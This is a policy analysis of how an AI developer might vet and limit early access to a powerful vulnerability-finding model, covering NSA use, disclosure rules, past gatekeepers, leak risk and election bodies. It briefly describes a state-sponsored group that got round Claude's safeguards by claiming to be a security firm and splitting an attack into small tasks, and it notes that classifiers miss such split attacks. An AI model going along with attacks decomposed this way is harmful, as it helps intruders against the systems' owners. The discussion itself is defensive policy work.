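For companies, the question about gain is probably the most useful. A browser maker loses customers when attackers exploit its browser, so it wants every flaw fixed. An exploit broker loses the market for an exploit once users install the maintainer's patch. Individual researchers can also be tempted to sell flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that a researcher who finds a critical flaw can usually earn more by selling it to a broker, a criminal or a state than by reporting it.

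The question about fixes also identifies applicants who mean well but have no choice about who receives their findings. According to IAPS, China channels newly discovered software flaws to the state, which either reports them to the developers or keeps them for attacks. A medical equipment maker there could have an excellent record and still have to hand over the flaws it found.

An assessor should treat the answers as separate tests rather than add them up into a score, since a clean record does not make up for a business selling exploits. Serious past misuse, or income that depends on security flaws staying unpatched, is a reason to refuse access, while an offensive mandate elsewhere in the organisation, or weak outside oversight, is a reason to offer narrower access.

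Even with good questions, an assessor will admit some of the wrong people. Suppose that 2% of applicants intend to misuse the model, and that the assessor catches 80% of them while wrongly rejecting 10% of the honest ones. About one in 200 admitted recipients would then be hostile, or about 23 in 5,000. The assessor would also reject roughly six honest defenders for every hostile applicant rejected. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a developer that admits thousands of recipients has to depend more on the terms of access than on the interview.

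A narrower version of the rule would admit trusted individuals instead of whole organisations. The developer would list the projects that public infrastructure depends on for its security and ask each project's leaders to nominate people. This would keep the number of recipients small and rely on the judgment of people who have seen the nominees' work. It would also suit open-source projects, which may have no company to vet.

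A patient attacker can earn a good reputation. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed for about two years to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In 2024, that person hid a backdoor in two releases. A Microsoft engineer discovered it only because his logins had become slightly slower. Nominations are therefore good evidence of skill but weaker evidence of loyalty.

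### Organisations that both defend and attack

The NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, is the best-documented hard case. In October the NSA (2026) announced defensive guidance written jointly with civilian bodies. Several months earlier, news organisations had reported that the agency was exploring how to use Mythos for attacks.

Axios first reported in April that the NSA had Mythos Preview, but its sources could not say what the agency was using it for. Most other recipients were searching their own systems for flaws. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Soon afterwards, officials told Bloomberg that the NSA was testing the model on Microsoft's software. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* adds that the officials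 did not say what the model had found, or whether the NSA already knew of the flaws.

In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations. Half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use and customise the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The Financial Times's sources expected the model to help infiltrate the networks of countries such as China and Iran, but did not know whether the engineers took part in live operations. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* gives a more cautious account of the same report, in which the NSA was beginning to explore offensive uses. The sources are all anonymous, so the safest reading is that the NSA was at least considering offensive use.

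American intelligence agencies also used Mythos for defense. They ran it against their own classified systems, and it found flaws within hours. The official who described the exercise said the model had found weaknesses quickly, but did not say it had exploited them quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) makes this distinction to correct a story, based on a senator's remark, that Mythos had broken into almost all of those systems. The flaws it found are still a good argument for giving the NSA some access, because a foreign spy with a similar model could find them too.

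The Microsoft tests are harder to classify. Government networks run on Microsoft's products, so the NSA needs to know their flaws to defend itself. If it reports a flaw, Microsoft can fix it for everyone, but the NSA can also keep the flaw secret and use it against foreign networks, which leaves every hospital that runs the same software vulnerable. Microsoft was also a Glasswing partner at the time, so one recipient was searching another's products, and this served the programme's purpose only if the NSA passed on the results.

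A developer can grant access only to an agency's defensive team, but this does not fully prevent the agency from turning the model on rivals. The agency's director can overrule that team, and the defensive and spying sides have good reasons to talk, since people who attack networks know what defenders should look for. The division can also change. The NSA merged its defensive and spying directorates in 2016, then set up a new Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019, partly because outsiders found the combined agency hard to deal with.

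One option is to route defensive access through bodies that don't carry out attacks. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* describes interest from civilian agencies such as the Departments of Energy and the Treasury, which help protect the electricity grid and the financial system. They could use the model to identify vulnerable companies and local governments. CISA had an even clearer defensive role, yet it lacked access in April when the NSA had it. Under the common-good rule, CISA should have had access first.

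An intermediary is only a partial safeguard, however. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access through AISI, which exists to test models. Going through such a body adds little protection unless it limits what its partners may do with the model.

The public accepts a delay in getting a useful product because recipients are meant to spend the time fixing things. Supporters of offensive access argue that hostile states will soon have similar models and that the United States should use its advantage first. Whatever its merits, that argument has little to do with giving defenders a head start. A government that wants the model for attacks should negotiate for it separately, and that contract should not count as a defender's place. Combining the two could also discourage other recipients, because a foreign telecoms company may hesitate to join if another member is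 looking for ways into its network.

Militaries raise the same problem, usually with less outside scrutiny. Private security firms vary more. A penetration testing firm counts as a defender here, even though its staff write exploits, because it breaks in with the owner's written permission and gives the owner the results. A firm that sells exploits to governments supplies buyers who want the flaws to stay open. Many firms do both, and the assessor should ask them what share of their income comes from each and whether they will report every flaw they find with the model to the maintainer, which a firm that depends on selling exploits will have trouble agreeing to.

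### Report the flaw or keep it

The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for deciding which security flaws its agencies may keep undisclosed. "Equities" means the competing interests of attack and defence. The government created the VEP in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. It published a new charter in 2017, after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked a collection of NSA attack tools (Dark Reading, 2017).

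Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains how the process works:

1. An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to the secretariat, and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, which include the CIA, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the State Department.
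3. They have five days to say how each option would affect their work. If they cannot agree, the board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to tell the vendor or the public.
5. If the board decides to keep the flaw, it looks again after a year. It meets sooner if the government learns that criminals or foreign states are already exploiting it.

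The 2017 charter puts the public interest in secure systems first unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using a flaw. Officials have claimed that more than 90% of the flaws reviewed go to vendors, but outsiders cannot check this. The only public figures are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that the board had reviewed in an earlier year and decided not to disclose. The intelligence agencies did not collect information on how many of the 39 had been patched.

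If the 90% figure applied that year, 39 disclosures would mean the board kept about four flaws at most. But the government did not publish the number it kept. Some flaws also never reach the board, because the process exempts those an agency buys under a confidentiality agreement and those a foreign partner supplies under a memorandum. The process is also policy, not law, so a president can change it. Jason Healey, a former CISA strategist, told Zetter Zero Day that he could easily imagine the default becoming "to keep unless there is a reason to disclose."

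*Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) connects the risks of government hacking tools with WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive malware outbreaks in 2017. Both used an exploit leaked by the Shadow Brokers to spread. Microsoft had published a patch before the leak, but many organisations had not installed it. WannaCry forced hospitals across England to cancel appointments.

AI makes keeping a flaw secret more dangerous, because doing so is safe only while nobody else finds it. A 2017 RAND study of one set of flaws from a private seller found that they generally lasted seven years or more. But a flaw that Mythos finds today may be within reach of an open-weight model in four to seven months, if attackers catch up as quickly as they have on AISI's tests. The board's next scheduled review would come only after a year. It would meet sooner if the government noticed somebody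 exploiting the flaw, but by then there would already be victims.

The other problem is volume, because a board of agencies can argue over a few dozen flaws a year, but Mythos Preview found thousands in a few weeks. In *After the Flood* (2026), Healey and Daniel argue that the coming flood of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the process. Agencies can also easily neglect it. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing its flaws, and that it did so internally instead of taking them to the National Security Council.

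A developer does not have to accept the VEP's decision on flaws found with its own model. It could make disclosure a condition of defensive access, requiring the agency to report every flaw it finds with the model to the maintainer within, say, seven business days, the deadline the VEP already sets after a vote to disclose. Refusing this condition would show that the agency wants the model for something other than defense. The developer should also check that its confidentiality terms do not give the agency an excuse to treat the findings as exempt.

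According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, the contract that Anthropic was finalising with the NSA in May barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the phrase "any lawful use", over which the company's talks with the Pentagon had broken down. Neither provision determines what happens to a flaw found in Microsoft's software.

### How earlier gatekeepers fared

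Companies and volunteers have vetted recipients of dangerous tools and secrets before. Three cases are especially relevant, and they turned out quite differently.

The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone, only to government agencies. In its transparency report of June 2021, NSO said that it reviewed customers on human-rights grounds, had refused more than $300 million in business and had cut off five customers since 2016. Weeks later, Amnesty International and a group of news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation of how customers used Pegasus. Amnesty examined 67 phones belonging to possible targets and found signs of attempted or successful infection on 37, including the phones of journalists and activists. NSO disputed the findings. That November, the US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist for supplying governments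 that had used its tools against such people.

NSO's vetting may have removed some bad customers, and the sales it refused probably lost it money. The vetting failed mainly because NSO checked customers before the sale but, by its own account, did not see whom they targeted afterward. It usually learned of abuse from outsiders and had to ask the customer for records. An AI developer that runs the model on its own servers can see far more of how customers use it, but it would give up that advantage if it installed the model on a government's classified network.

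Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has told security companies about flaws shortly before Microsoft publishes patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. Firms that sell attack tools are not eligible. MAPP's purpose is close to Glasswing's, and it carries a similar risk that recipients will misuse their early access.

In 2012, code for attacking a serious flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his data in the code. Microsoft traced the leak to Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a member of its advance-notice programme, and expelled the company. In July 2025, attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at about the time members received their final advance notice. Microsoft investigated whether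 a member had leaked the details. The timing made a leak plausible but did not prove one, because a researcher had demonstrated an earlier version of the attack at a contest in May.

Microsoft responded by limiting what it shared, which was more useful than another round of vetting. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had stopped sending demonstration code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members would instead get a written description when the patch came out. They could still protect their customers, though later, and would no longer have anything an attacker could use before the patch. Similarly, if a developer only partly trusts an applicant, it can keep the model and send the findings about the applicant's own products.

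Security teams from different versions of Linux use the private linux-distros mailing list to prepare fixes for flaws that are not yet public. Its rules are the closest existing example of a working common-good test. A member must maintain an operating system that people outside its own organisation use, have a public record of fixing security problems promptly for at least a year, and help with the list's work. Someone established in the community must vouch for the applicant. Members may share what they learn only with colleagues who need it to make the fix, and an embargo lasts at most 14 days.

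That time limit may matter as much as the membership rules. If a message leaks on the tenth day, attackers gain four days before the limit expires. The limit also stops members from keeping an inconvenient flaw secret for longer. The volunteers who run the list had already seen a similar list compromised. In 2011 an intruder broke into the server of vendor-sec, an older list that had carried the same kind of secrets. When the administrator announced the break-in, the intruder returned and wrecked the machine, and the list closed.

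An AI developer can adopt the public criteria, the vouching and the duty to contribute. The 14-day limit is too short for access to the model, because recipients need months to search their software. But the developer can still set a short limit for each flaw, so that a recipient who has the model for twelve weeks keeps each finding to itself for no more than one or two weeks.

### What the terms of access can and cannot stop

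Terms matter most when the screening was wrong. Each of the usual ones limits a particular kind of misuse and leaves an obvious gap.

| Term | How it limits harm | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Own code only | The recipient may search only software or systems it owns | Finding a flaw in a shared component that rivals also use |
| Named users | Each person has an account and a strong login | A named user who is dishonest, or who is acting on orders |
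| Logging | The developer records what users ask and what the model produces | Harm done before anyone reads the record |
| Classifiers | Software detects and blocks requests that look like attacks | An attack split into steps that each look harmless |
| Duty to disclose | Every flaw goes to the maintainer by a deadline | A recipient that hides a finding where nobody can look |
| Expiry | Access ends on a set date unless the recipient renews it | Use of exploits it has already built |
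| Revocation | The developer can cut off access at once | Use of an older model, a copy on the recipient's own machines, or anything already learned |

The simplest limit is to let recipients use the model only on their own code, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. Read strictly, it would exclude hospitals and water utilities, which write almost none of the software they depend on. A better rule would cover systems that the recipient owns or has written permission to test. The developer can enforce this fairly well for source code by having the recipient use the model in an isolated environment that contains only approved projects. But commercial products contain many open-source components that competitors also use, so a company that honestly searches its own product will also learn about flaws in its competitors' products. The rule therefore needs to include a duty to disclose such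 flaws.

A developer could use its logs to check that duty by comparing the flaws the model confirmed for a recipient with the reports maintainers received. If the model confirmed 40 flaws and maintainers heard about 25, the developer can ask the recipient about the other 15. Some will be duplicates or harmless. But a complete log also lists unpatched flaws by potential victim, so a thief might want it more than the model itself. The developer should encrypt the log, let very few people read it, and delete the details of each flaw once its patch is out.

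Recipients will object to logging for their own reasons. A bank may not want an AI company to hold a description of its weaknesses, and an intelligence agency will almost certainly refuse. According to The Decoder, Mythos appealed to the NSA partly because it could run on the older chips in the agency's classified networks. A developer probably cannot read logs on such a network, so it would have to trust the agency's own inspectors, which is close to the position NSO was in.

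The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for attacks in 2025 claimed to work for a legitimate security firm and split the operation into small tasks. Stricter classifiers would catch more such attacks, but they would also obstruct legitimate defenders like the Hugging Face staff whom Anthropic's models refused to help during an intrusion. For vetted defenders, a reasonable compromise is to allow work on a copy of a system and block live attacks on anything the recipient has not registered. OpenAI's general model behaved in much this way for verified users in May.

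Expiry dates for access get too little attention. When access simply continues, the developer has to find a reason to remove a recipient, which can be awkward if the recipient is a large customer or a government. If access lapses after twelve weeks, the recipient has to ask again and can be expected to show what it fixed, and to explain itself if it found many flaws but reported none.

The NSA's experience in June is an example of revocation. After the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of its sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. An American official said the NSA's red teams had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing,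 but The Next Web reported that the agency could keep using Mythos on classified networks.

If all of that is right, the cut-off took the model away from the people testing the government's own defences and may have let other uses continue. This seems to have been unintended, and it happened because permission depended on which contract a team had used. A developer that expects to revoke access should therefore record the purpose of each grant as well as the contract behind it. It should also decide in advance which defensive work recipients may finish, because a recipient that loses the model halfway through a repair may be left with a list of flaws and no tested fixes.

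Together, the screening and the terms give a fairly clear order of treatment. A software maker with a good record can have the ordinary terms. A penetration-testing firm should register each client's permission before it tests. An intelligence agency or a military could use the model to search its own systems, provided that the developer can monitor the service and the recipient discloses everything the model finds in other people's products. If it won't accept those terms, the developer can offer to have its own staff or a civilian agency run the tests. A company whose main business is selling exploits should wait for general release. Governments that might use the model against their own courts or voters need a separate assessment, based on more than whether they have a spy agency.

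### The April leak and the arithmetic of long lists

Even a well-chosen recipient can lose control of its access, and so can the developer's own suppliers. In April, outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), they worked out where to find the model partly from information about Anthropic's earlier practices that hackers had stolen from another supplier, Mercor, a start-up that provides AI training data.

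Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later. The group had been using the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced it, and still had access. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported its account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that its core systems were affected.

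The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity work. That is reassuring about these particular people, but the claim came from a person familiar with the group, and a hostile group would be unlikely to demonstrate its access to a journalist. It is more worrying that outsiders apparently used one of the most closely guarded models in the world for two weeks before the public heard about it. A login tied to a named person and an approved device, or an alert for unfamiliar users, might have stopped them. Access should have required more than guessing the model's location.

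Members of Congress later asked the White House's cyber office for contingency plans covering model theft and unauthorised access, among other things, according to MeriTalk. A developer needs such a plan before it gives anyone access. The plan should cover at least who can shut off access at night and how quickly the other recipients will hear about it.

The risk also grows with the number of recipients. The table shows the chance of at least one leak during the restricted period, assuming recipients leak independently.

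| Chance for each recipient | 50 recipients | 200 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% |

Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 between April and June. At these invented rates, that expansion would have been fairly safe if the recipients were very careful, but reckless if they were careless. To keep the risk that at least one recipient misuses the model below 10%, each recipient's chance of misusing it would have to be below about one in 475 with 50 recipients, and below about one in 1,900 with 200.

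A few badly protected recipients can create most of the risk of a leak, which an average across all recipients would hide. Suppose that 190 recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking, and ten badly protected ones each have a 5% chance. The chance of at least one leak is about 50%. Leaving out those ten lowers it to 17%, while leaving out a hundred of the others lowers it only to about 45%. Some badly protected recipients may be the small utilities and hospitals that most need help, which is a good reason to have a specialist firm run the model for them instead of giving them logins.

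The other doubtful assumption is that each recipient's risk of leaking the model is independent of the others'. Recipients may share a contractor or login system, and one failure there can expose the model however few recipients there are. If a shared supplier has a 5% chance of leaking, the total risk for 50 very careful recipients rises from about 5% to about 10%. The developer should therefore apply the same security checks to its own suppliers as to recipients, and count those suppliers when it decides how many organisations it can safely admit.

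A leaked login is also much less serious than a stolen model. As long as the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can close the account and see what the intruder did. If recipients hold copies on their own machines, a thief can take one, and changing the list of recipients later won't get it back.

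## Access for election offices, courts, parties and the press

Besides keeping power and water running, a democracy under attack has to make sure that voters can register and vote, officials can count the votes, courts can settle disputes about the result, and the public can find out what happened. Election offices, courts, legislatures, parties, newsrooms and election monitors do this work, often on small budgets. Giving them early access creates a problem that doesn't arise with hospitals, because some of them compete with each other. If a developer helps one party repair its systems and leaves a rival exposed, it affects the election even if it didn't intend to.

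### What early access would do for each institution

| Institution | What an attacker could do | What early access could help with |
|---|---|---|
| Election offices | Alter voter registrations, take down the results website | Checking their networks, websites and settings |
| Makers of voting equipment | Find one flaw that works in many places | Searching their code and writing patches well before a vote |
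| Courts | Leak sealed files, block filings in an urgent election case | Checking filing systems and remote logins |
| Legislatures | Read members' email, stop a vote | Checking email, voting and document systems |
| Parties and campaigns | Steal and publish email, redirect donations | Checking accounts, websites and donor databases |
| Newsrooms | Expose sources, publish a false result under a trusted name | Checking publishing systems and the tools that receive leaks |
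| Election monitors | Alter reports that observers send from polling stations | Checking reporting apps and databases |

Paper records affect which of these repairs matter most. In 2016 a quarter of American votes went through paperless systems, but nearly every vote now leaves a paper record that officials can check by hand, according to the Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026). If officials check the paper, an attack on a counting machine may cause delay and argument without changing the winner. An American election office would therefore probably gain more from checking its registration database and results website than its counting machines, though a country that votes without paper should check the machines first. Political parties have no similar backup against email leaks, because leaked messages can't be made private again.

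Finding a flaw in election equipment is sometimes easier than fixing it. *Security Vulnerability in a Voting System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher who used a flaw that had been public for nearly four years and that reveals the order in which people cast their ballots. Without touching a voting machine, the researcher gave an AI coding agent the original paper on the flaw, the early-voting lists and the published file of anonymous ballots to analyse how people had voted in Georgia's May 2026 primary. Georgia is one of 21 states that use the affected scanners, and all of them could have learned about the flaw without an unreleased model.

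### Protecting a party without helping it win

A general model that can search a party's code for security flaws can also draft its leaflets and look for damaging facts about its opponents. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With safeguards off, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and they would still have needed substantial human direction. Loosening only the cyber safeguards would prevent the most serious of these uses, but a party with early access would still have a better assistant than a rival without it.

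OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans mass-produced messaging for or against a candidate, but lets campaigns use its products for planning, translation and everyday writing. That rule is reasonable for products that every campaign can buy, but pre-release access needs a stricter one, because using the model even for internal planning gives a campaign an unfair advantage if its opponents cannot use it too.

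A simple test is whether the work would be useful to the party if nobody were attacking it. Sorting undecided voters would still be useful, but repairing a donor database's login page would not. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, made a similar distinction for a security nonprofit in *Advisory Opinion 2018-12* (2019). The nonprofit could secure a campaign's computers but not pay for the computers, which the campaign would have needed anyway.

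A developer can build this test into the product by giving parties a tool that examines only the code and systems they have registered. Because parties have a motive to attack each other, the tool should report any flaw in shared software directly to the software's maker.

### What developers offered before the 2026 midterms

The midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first US national elections after Mythos Preview. In April, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, had urged Anthropic to extend the protections of its Glasswing programme to election software. *Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI*, published in the newsletter electionscience, suggested adding election technology firms to the programme. In its own April post on elections, Anthropic covered political bias, misuse and voter information but did not offer election bodies cyber access.

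In *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent*, Whelan (2026) wrote in August that Anthropic had invited no election authority or election technology vendor into Glasswing. Whelan attributes this to elections bringing AI companies few customers and little revenue. Anthropic has not named the roughly 150 organisations it added in June, so outsiders cannot confirm whether they include any election authorities or vendors.

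In May, OpenAI offered its cyber products to registered American makers of voting systems and arranged to brief the national associations of state election officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026). On 20 October, it announced that it had offered free special access to state election authorities and to manufacturers registered with the Election Assistance Commission, the federal body that certifies voting equipment. It was also working with election service vendors. Registration is a good criterion because the list is public and does not depend on anyone's politics.

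OpenAI did not name any manufacturer or state that had accepted its offer, or say when it made the offer to the states. A state that first heard about it on 20 October would have had two weeks before the vote, enough time to check some settings but hardly enough to test new software. Counties and towns do much of the practical work in American elections, and the subsidised access OpenAI announced for local governments in September might have reached some of them.

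Google opened its own early-access scheme, Fairwind, on 2 September. The scheme gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms, and has more than 650 partners, according to Flynn (2026) in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. A week later, Richardson (2026) listed Fairwind among the free tools for election officials, campaigns and journalists in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*.

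Applicants to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* go through Google's cloud sales team and a background check. Recipients may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. Congressional campaigns and local newspapers rarely have a security team of any kind, so many of them could not have used the model.

None of the three companies' election announcements names an election office, voting machine maker, party or newsroom as a recipient of early access, and none mentions courts. The closest thing to a documented result came five days before the vote, when McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts are using AI to help secure election infrastructure* that security experts working with AI had found a flaw in logistics software used by an independent agency for election information. This shows that AI can help find flaws in election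 software, but not that an early-access programme reached an election office.

The election security centre reported limited threats on election day (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). This doesn't show that the offers worked, because it isn't clear that anybody accepted them. Equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote.

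In August, election security researchers warned that people could use real flaws in voting equipment to make unsupported claims that a result was rigged, according to a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. An election office with early access should therefore prepare a public explanation with each patch, covering whether anyone had exploited the flaw and how officials can check the count without the affected machine. Keeping the flaw secret until after the election would be worse than disclosing it if someone else found it first.

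### Rules that kept earlier offers neutral

American law bars companies from giving money or services to federal candidates, and a discount can count as a gift. Companies that wanted to protect campaigns from hackers therefore had to show that they were not buying influence or helping a favoured candidate. The rules they followed are the best available model for early access to AI.

| Programme | Who qualifies | Price |
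|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AccountGuard (2018) | Candidates at every level, national and state parties, campaign technology vendors, think tanks and democracy nonprofits that use Microsoft's email or office software | Free |
| Defending Digital Campaigns (2019) | Registered national party committees. House candidates with $50,000 in receipts this election cycle and Senate candidates with $100,000, or either once on the general election ballot. Presidential candidates above 5% in national polls | Free or reduced |
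| Area 1 Security (2019) | Organisations with fewer than 5,000 full-time employees that offer the company a significant research opportunity, whether political or not | $1,337 a year for campaigns |
| Cloudflare for Campaigns | American campaigns that meet the Defending Digital Campaigns thresholds. Other campaigns can buy it | Free if eligible |
| Cloudflare's Athenian Project (2017) | Election websites of American state and local governments | Free |

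Microsoft's AccountGuard offered security training, warnings when state-backed hackers targeted an account, and help after a break-in. In *Advisory Opinion Request (Microsoft Corporation)*, Baran (2018) argued on Microsoft's behalf that a hacked campaign would damage the company's reputation and that the programme would supply valuable data on threats. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2018-11* (2018) noted that the offer was nonpartisan and accepted these as commercial reasons, though a wish for publicity or goodwill would not have been enough.

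The Campaign Legal Center's *Comments on Advisory Opinion Request 2018-11, Draft A* (2018) objected that Microsoft did not propose to offer the same free services to its non-political customers. According to Roll Call's *Campaigns, Parties Can Accept Free Service From Microsoft, FEC Says* (2018), the centre also objected that technology companies were offering cheap services to lawmakers who could regulate them. The second objection is serious for AI developers, because a legislature may be writing rules for the company that offers it free access, and a court may soon hear a case against that company. Treating political parties equally does not solve this problem. A court or legislature could reduce it by paying the ordinary public-sector price, leaving the decision to its technical staff, and opening the contract to inspection.

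Area 1, which sold protection against fraudulent email, first asked the FEC to approve a deal for campaigns outside its normal pricing. In a draft opinion, the FEC (2019) called this a prohibited contribution because it departed from the company's ordinary business. The FEC's *AOR 2019-07* (2019) shows that Area 1 withdrew the request before a vote. Within a week, the company proposed putting campaigns in a cheap tier that already served nonprofits and start-ups, and the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2019-12* (2019) approved that plan. An AI developer should likewise admit parties to a programme that already serves other defenders, on the same terms, instead of designing a special one for politicians.

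Defending Digital Campaigns is a nonprofit that distributes security products from many companies to campaigns. It committed to approaching all eligible committees consistently and offering the same services to every committee in a given race. The FEC also required it to refuse foreign donations, disclose its donors publicly, and take money only from individuals, foundations and certain corporations. The FEC based its approval on the threat of foreign hacking, so the approval could lapse if that threat declined. By December 2024 the nonprofit had given campaigns more than $7.9 million in products and services, according to Defending Digital Campaigns (2024).

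A published threshold prevents favouritism because the developer sets it before knowing who will apply. Each party can check whether it and its rivals qualify. The developer doesn't have to judge any party's policies, and a rejected party can see why it was rejected.

Other companies can rely on these opinions only if their plans are the same in every way that matters, so a developer with a new kind of model should request its own early. The FEC answered Microsoft in three weeks but took more than eight months to answer Defending Digital Campaigns, far longer than a 12-week head start. State and foreign laws may require separate approval. Cloudflare, which protects websites, charged campaigns abroad partly because of regulatory hurdles, according to MSSP Alert.

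### Where a published threshold fails

New parties and candidates qualify late. If an established House candidate raises $50,000 in the first month of the cycle and a newcomer raises $5,000 a month, the newcomer qualifies nine months later, or on reaching the general election ballot if that comes first. By then the head start may be over. The presidential rule can also exclude newcomers, because a candidate whom pollsters leave out of their surveys cannot reach 5%. The Libertarian Party's national committee qualifies automatically, but its presidential nominee would not if polling at 3%.

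Established parties may also have written the rule. The first directors of Defending Digital Campaigns were a Democrat, a Republican and a former security official who had served administrations of both parties. That mix protects well against favouring one major party, but much less well against favouring both over everyone else. However, the eleven national committees that qualified in 2019 included those of the Constitution, Green and Libertarian parties.

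Lower thresholds and several ways to qualify would help more candidates get access. In Ohio, the nonprofit Defending Digital Campaigns serves local candidates who have raised as little as $2,000, according to its *Campaigns, committees and parties*. A developer could also accept a set number of voters' signatures, or evidence that a foreign state had already attacked the candidate. Someone without a stake in the election should set the thresholds and keep them fixed until it is over.

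Newsrooms are harder to define than parties because they don't have to qualify for a ballot. Cloudflare's Project Galileo had protected nearly 1,000 journalists, humanitarian groups, civil rights activists and other vulnerable people and organisations by the time Cloudflare announced its campaign service. A developer could require a record of regular original reporting and a named person responsible for corrections, without considering the newsroom's politics. It should also let newsrooms keep confidential material out of the system, because a reporter investigating an AI company cannot safely enter sources' identities into that company's model.

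Even a fair threshold doesn't produce equal protection. If two parties receive the same login but one has ten security engineers and the other has none, the offer mostly helps the first. The FEC's opinion records the nonprofit's view that the "vast majority of campaigns" cannot afford full-time security staff. The developer should offer each party the same amount of finished work, such as a complete check of its email and website, and give more staff time to those that need it.

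A neutral rule may also admit a party that wants to end free elections. That is easier to accept if the developer offers only a service that finds and fixes security flaws in the party's own systems, which is another reason not to give parties the model itself.

### Trusted intermediaries and shared suppliers

Small parties and election offices need somebody to run the model for them. A government agency is the obvious candidate, and OpenAI planned in April to reach small operators partly through CISA-supported programmes, along with security vendors and sector organisations (*Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, 2026). Going through CISA has since become much less promising for American election offices.

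The federal government cut its funding for the network through which election offices and vendors shared security warnings (Brennan Center, 2026). Before the midterms, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry was also weakening. Many local officials across the political spectrum told NPR that they were avoiding sharing voter data or security information with federal agencies because they feared it would be used against them. In October, Collins (2026) reported that Trump officials had asked CISA to secretly hack a voting machine and not to disclose any flaws it found. An election office would be foolish to send a list of its weaknesses to an agency that might have to leave them unfixed.

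Whelan proposes a civil-society intermediary instead, starting in Europe. It would stay in contact with election authorities between elections and bring them together with companies that hold information about threats. Whelan says companies have asked for such a neutral, non-commercial arrangement. The proposal draws on work by International IDEA and the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), which support elections around the world, and by CaraDem, where Whelan is an adviser. The gap Whelan describes is real, but the connection to CaraDem is a reason to hold an open competition for the role.

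Some technology companies already help campaigns and election authorities through intermediaries. Google reaches American campaigns through Defending Digital Campaigns and election authorities elsewhere through IFES. Cloudflare has worked with IFES and two American democracy institutes to protect foreign election bodies, according to Plushcap. But these intermediaries mostly hand out finished products, such as login keys and website protection. An intermediary that searched several parties' systems for flaws would pose a greater risk, because it would know how to break into all of them.

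It would therefore need a separate team for each party, a short deadline for deleting findings after the repair, and public disclosure of its funding. It would also need the developer's permission. Fairwind's ban on sharing would rule it out. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that OpenAI, however, lets vetted security companies use its cyber models on behalf of their customers.

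Helping a shared supplier is simpler, because every party's voters use the same machines and a repair favours no party, whoever owns the supplier. In 2018 three companies sold and serviced more than 90% of American voting equipment. Vendors have sometimes resisted scrutiny. According to cmarmitage's *In 7 Months, 90% of Americans Will Vote on Easily Hackable Machines*, one of the three, ES&S, warned election offices in 2018 that it would sue them if they supplied machines to a hacking conference. ES&S and two other makers later opened equipment to vetted researchers, who could publish their findings after a set period, according to IT-ISAC, an industry security group. A developer should require any vendor that gets early access to do the same.

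Developers need to take more care with campaign suppliers. In the United States, ActBlue processes donations for Democrats and WinRed for Republicans, so helping only one would be much like helping its party. A developer should make both the same offer at the same time.

### Two parties, an election office and one place

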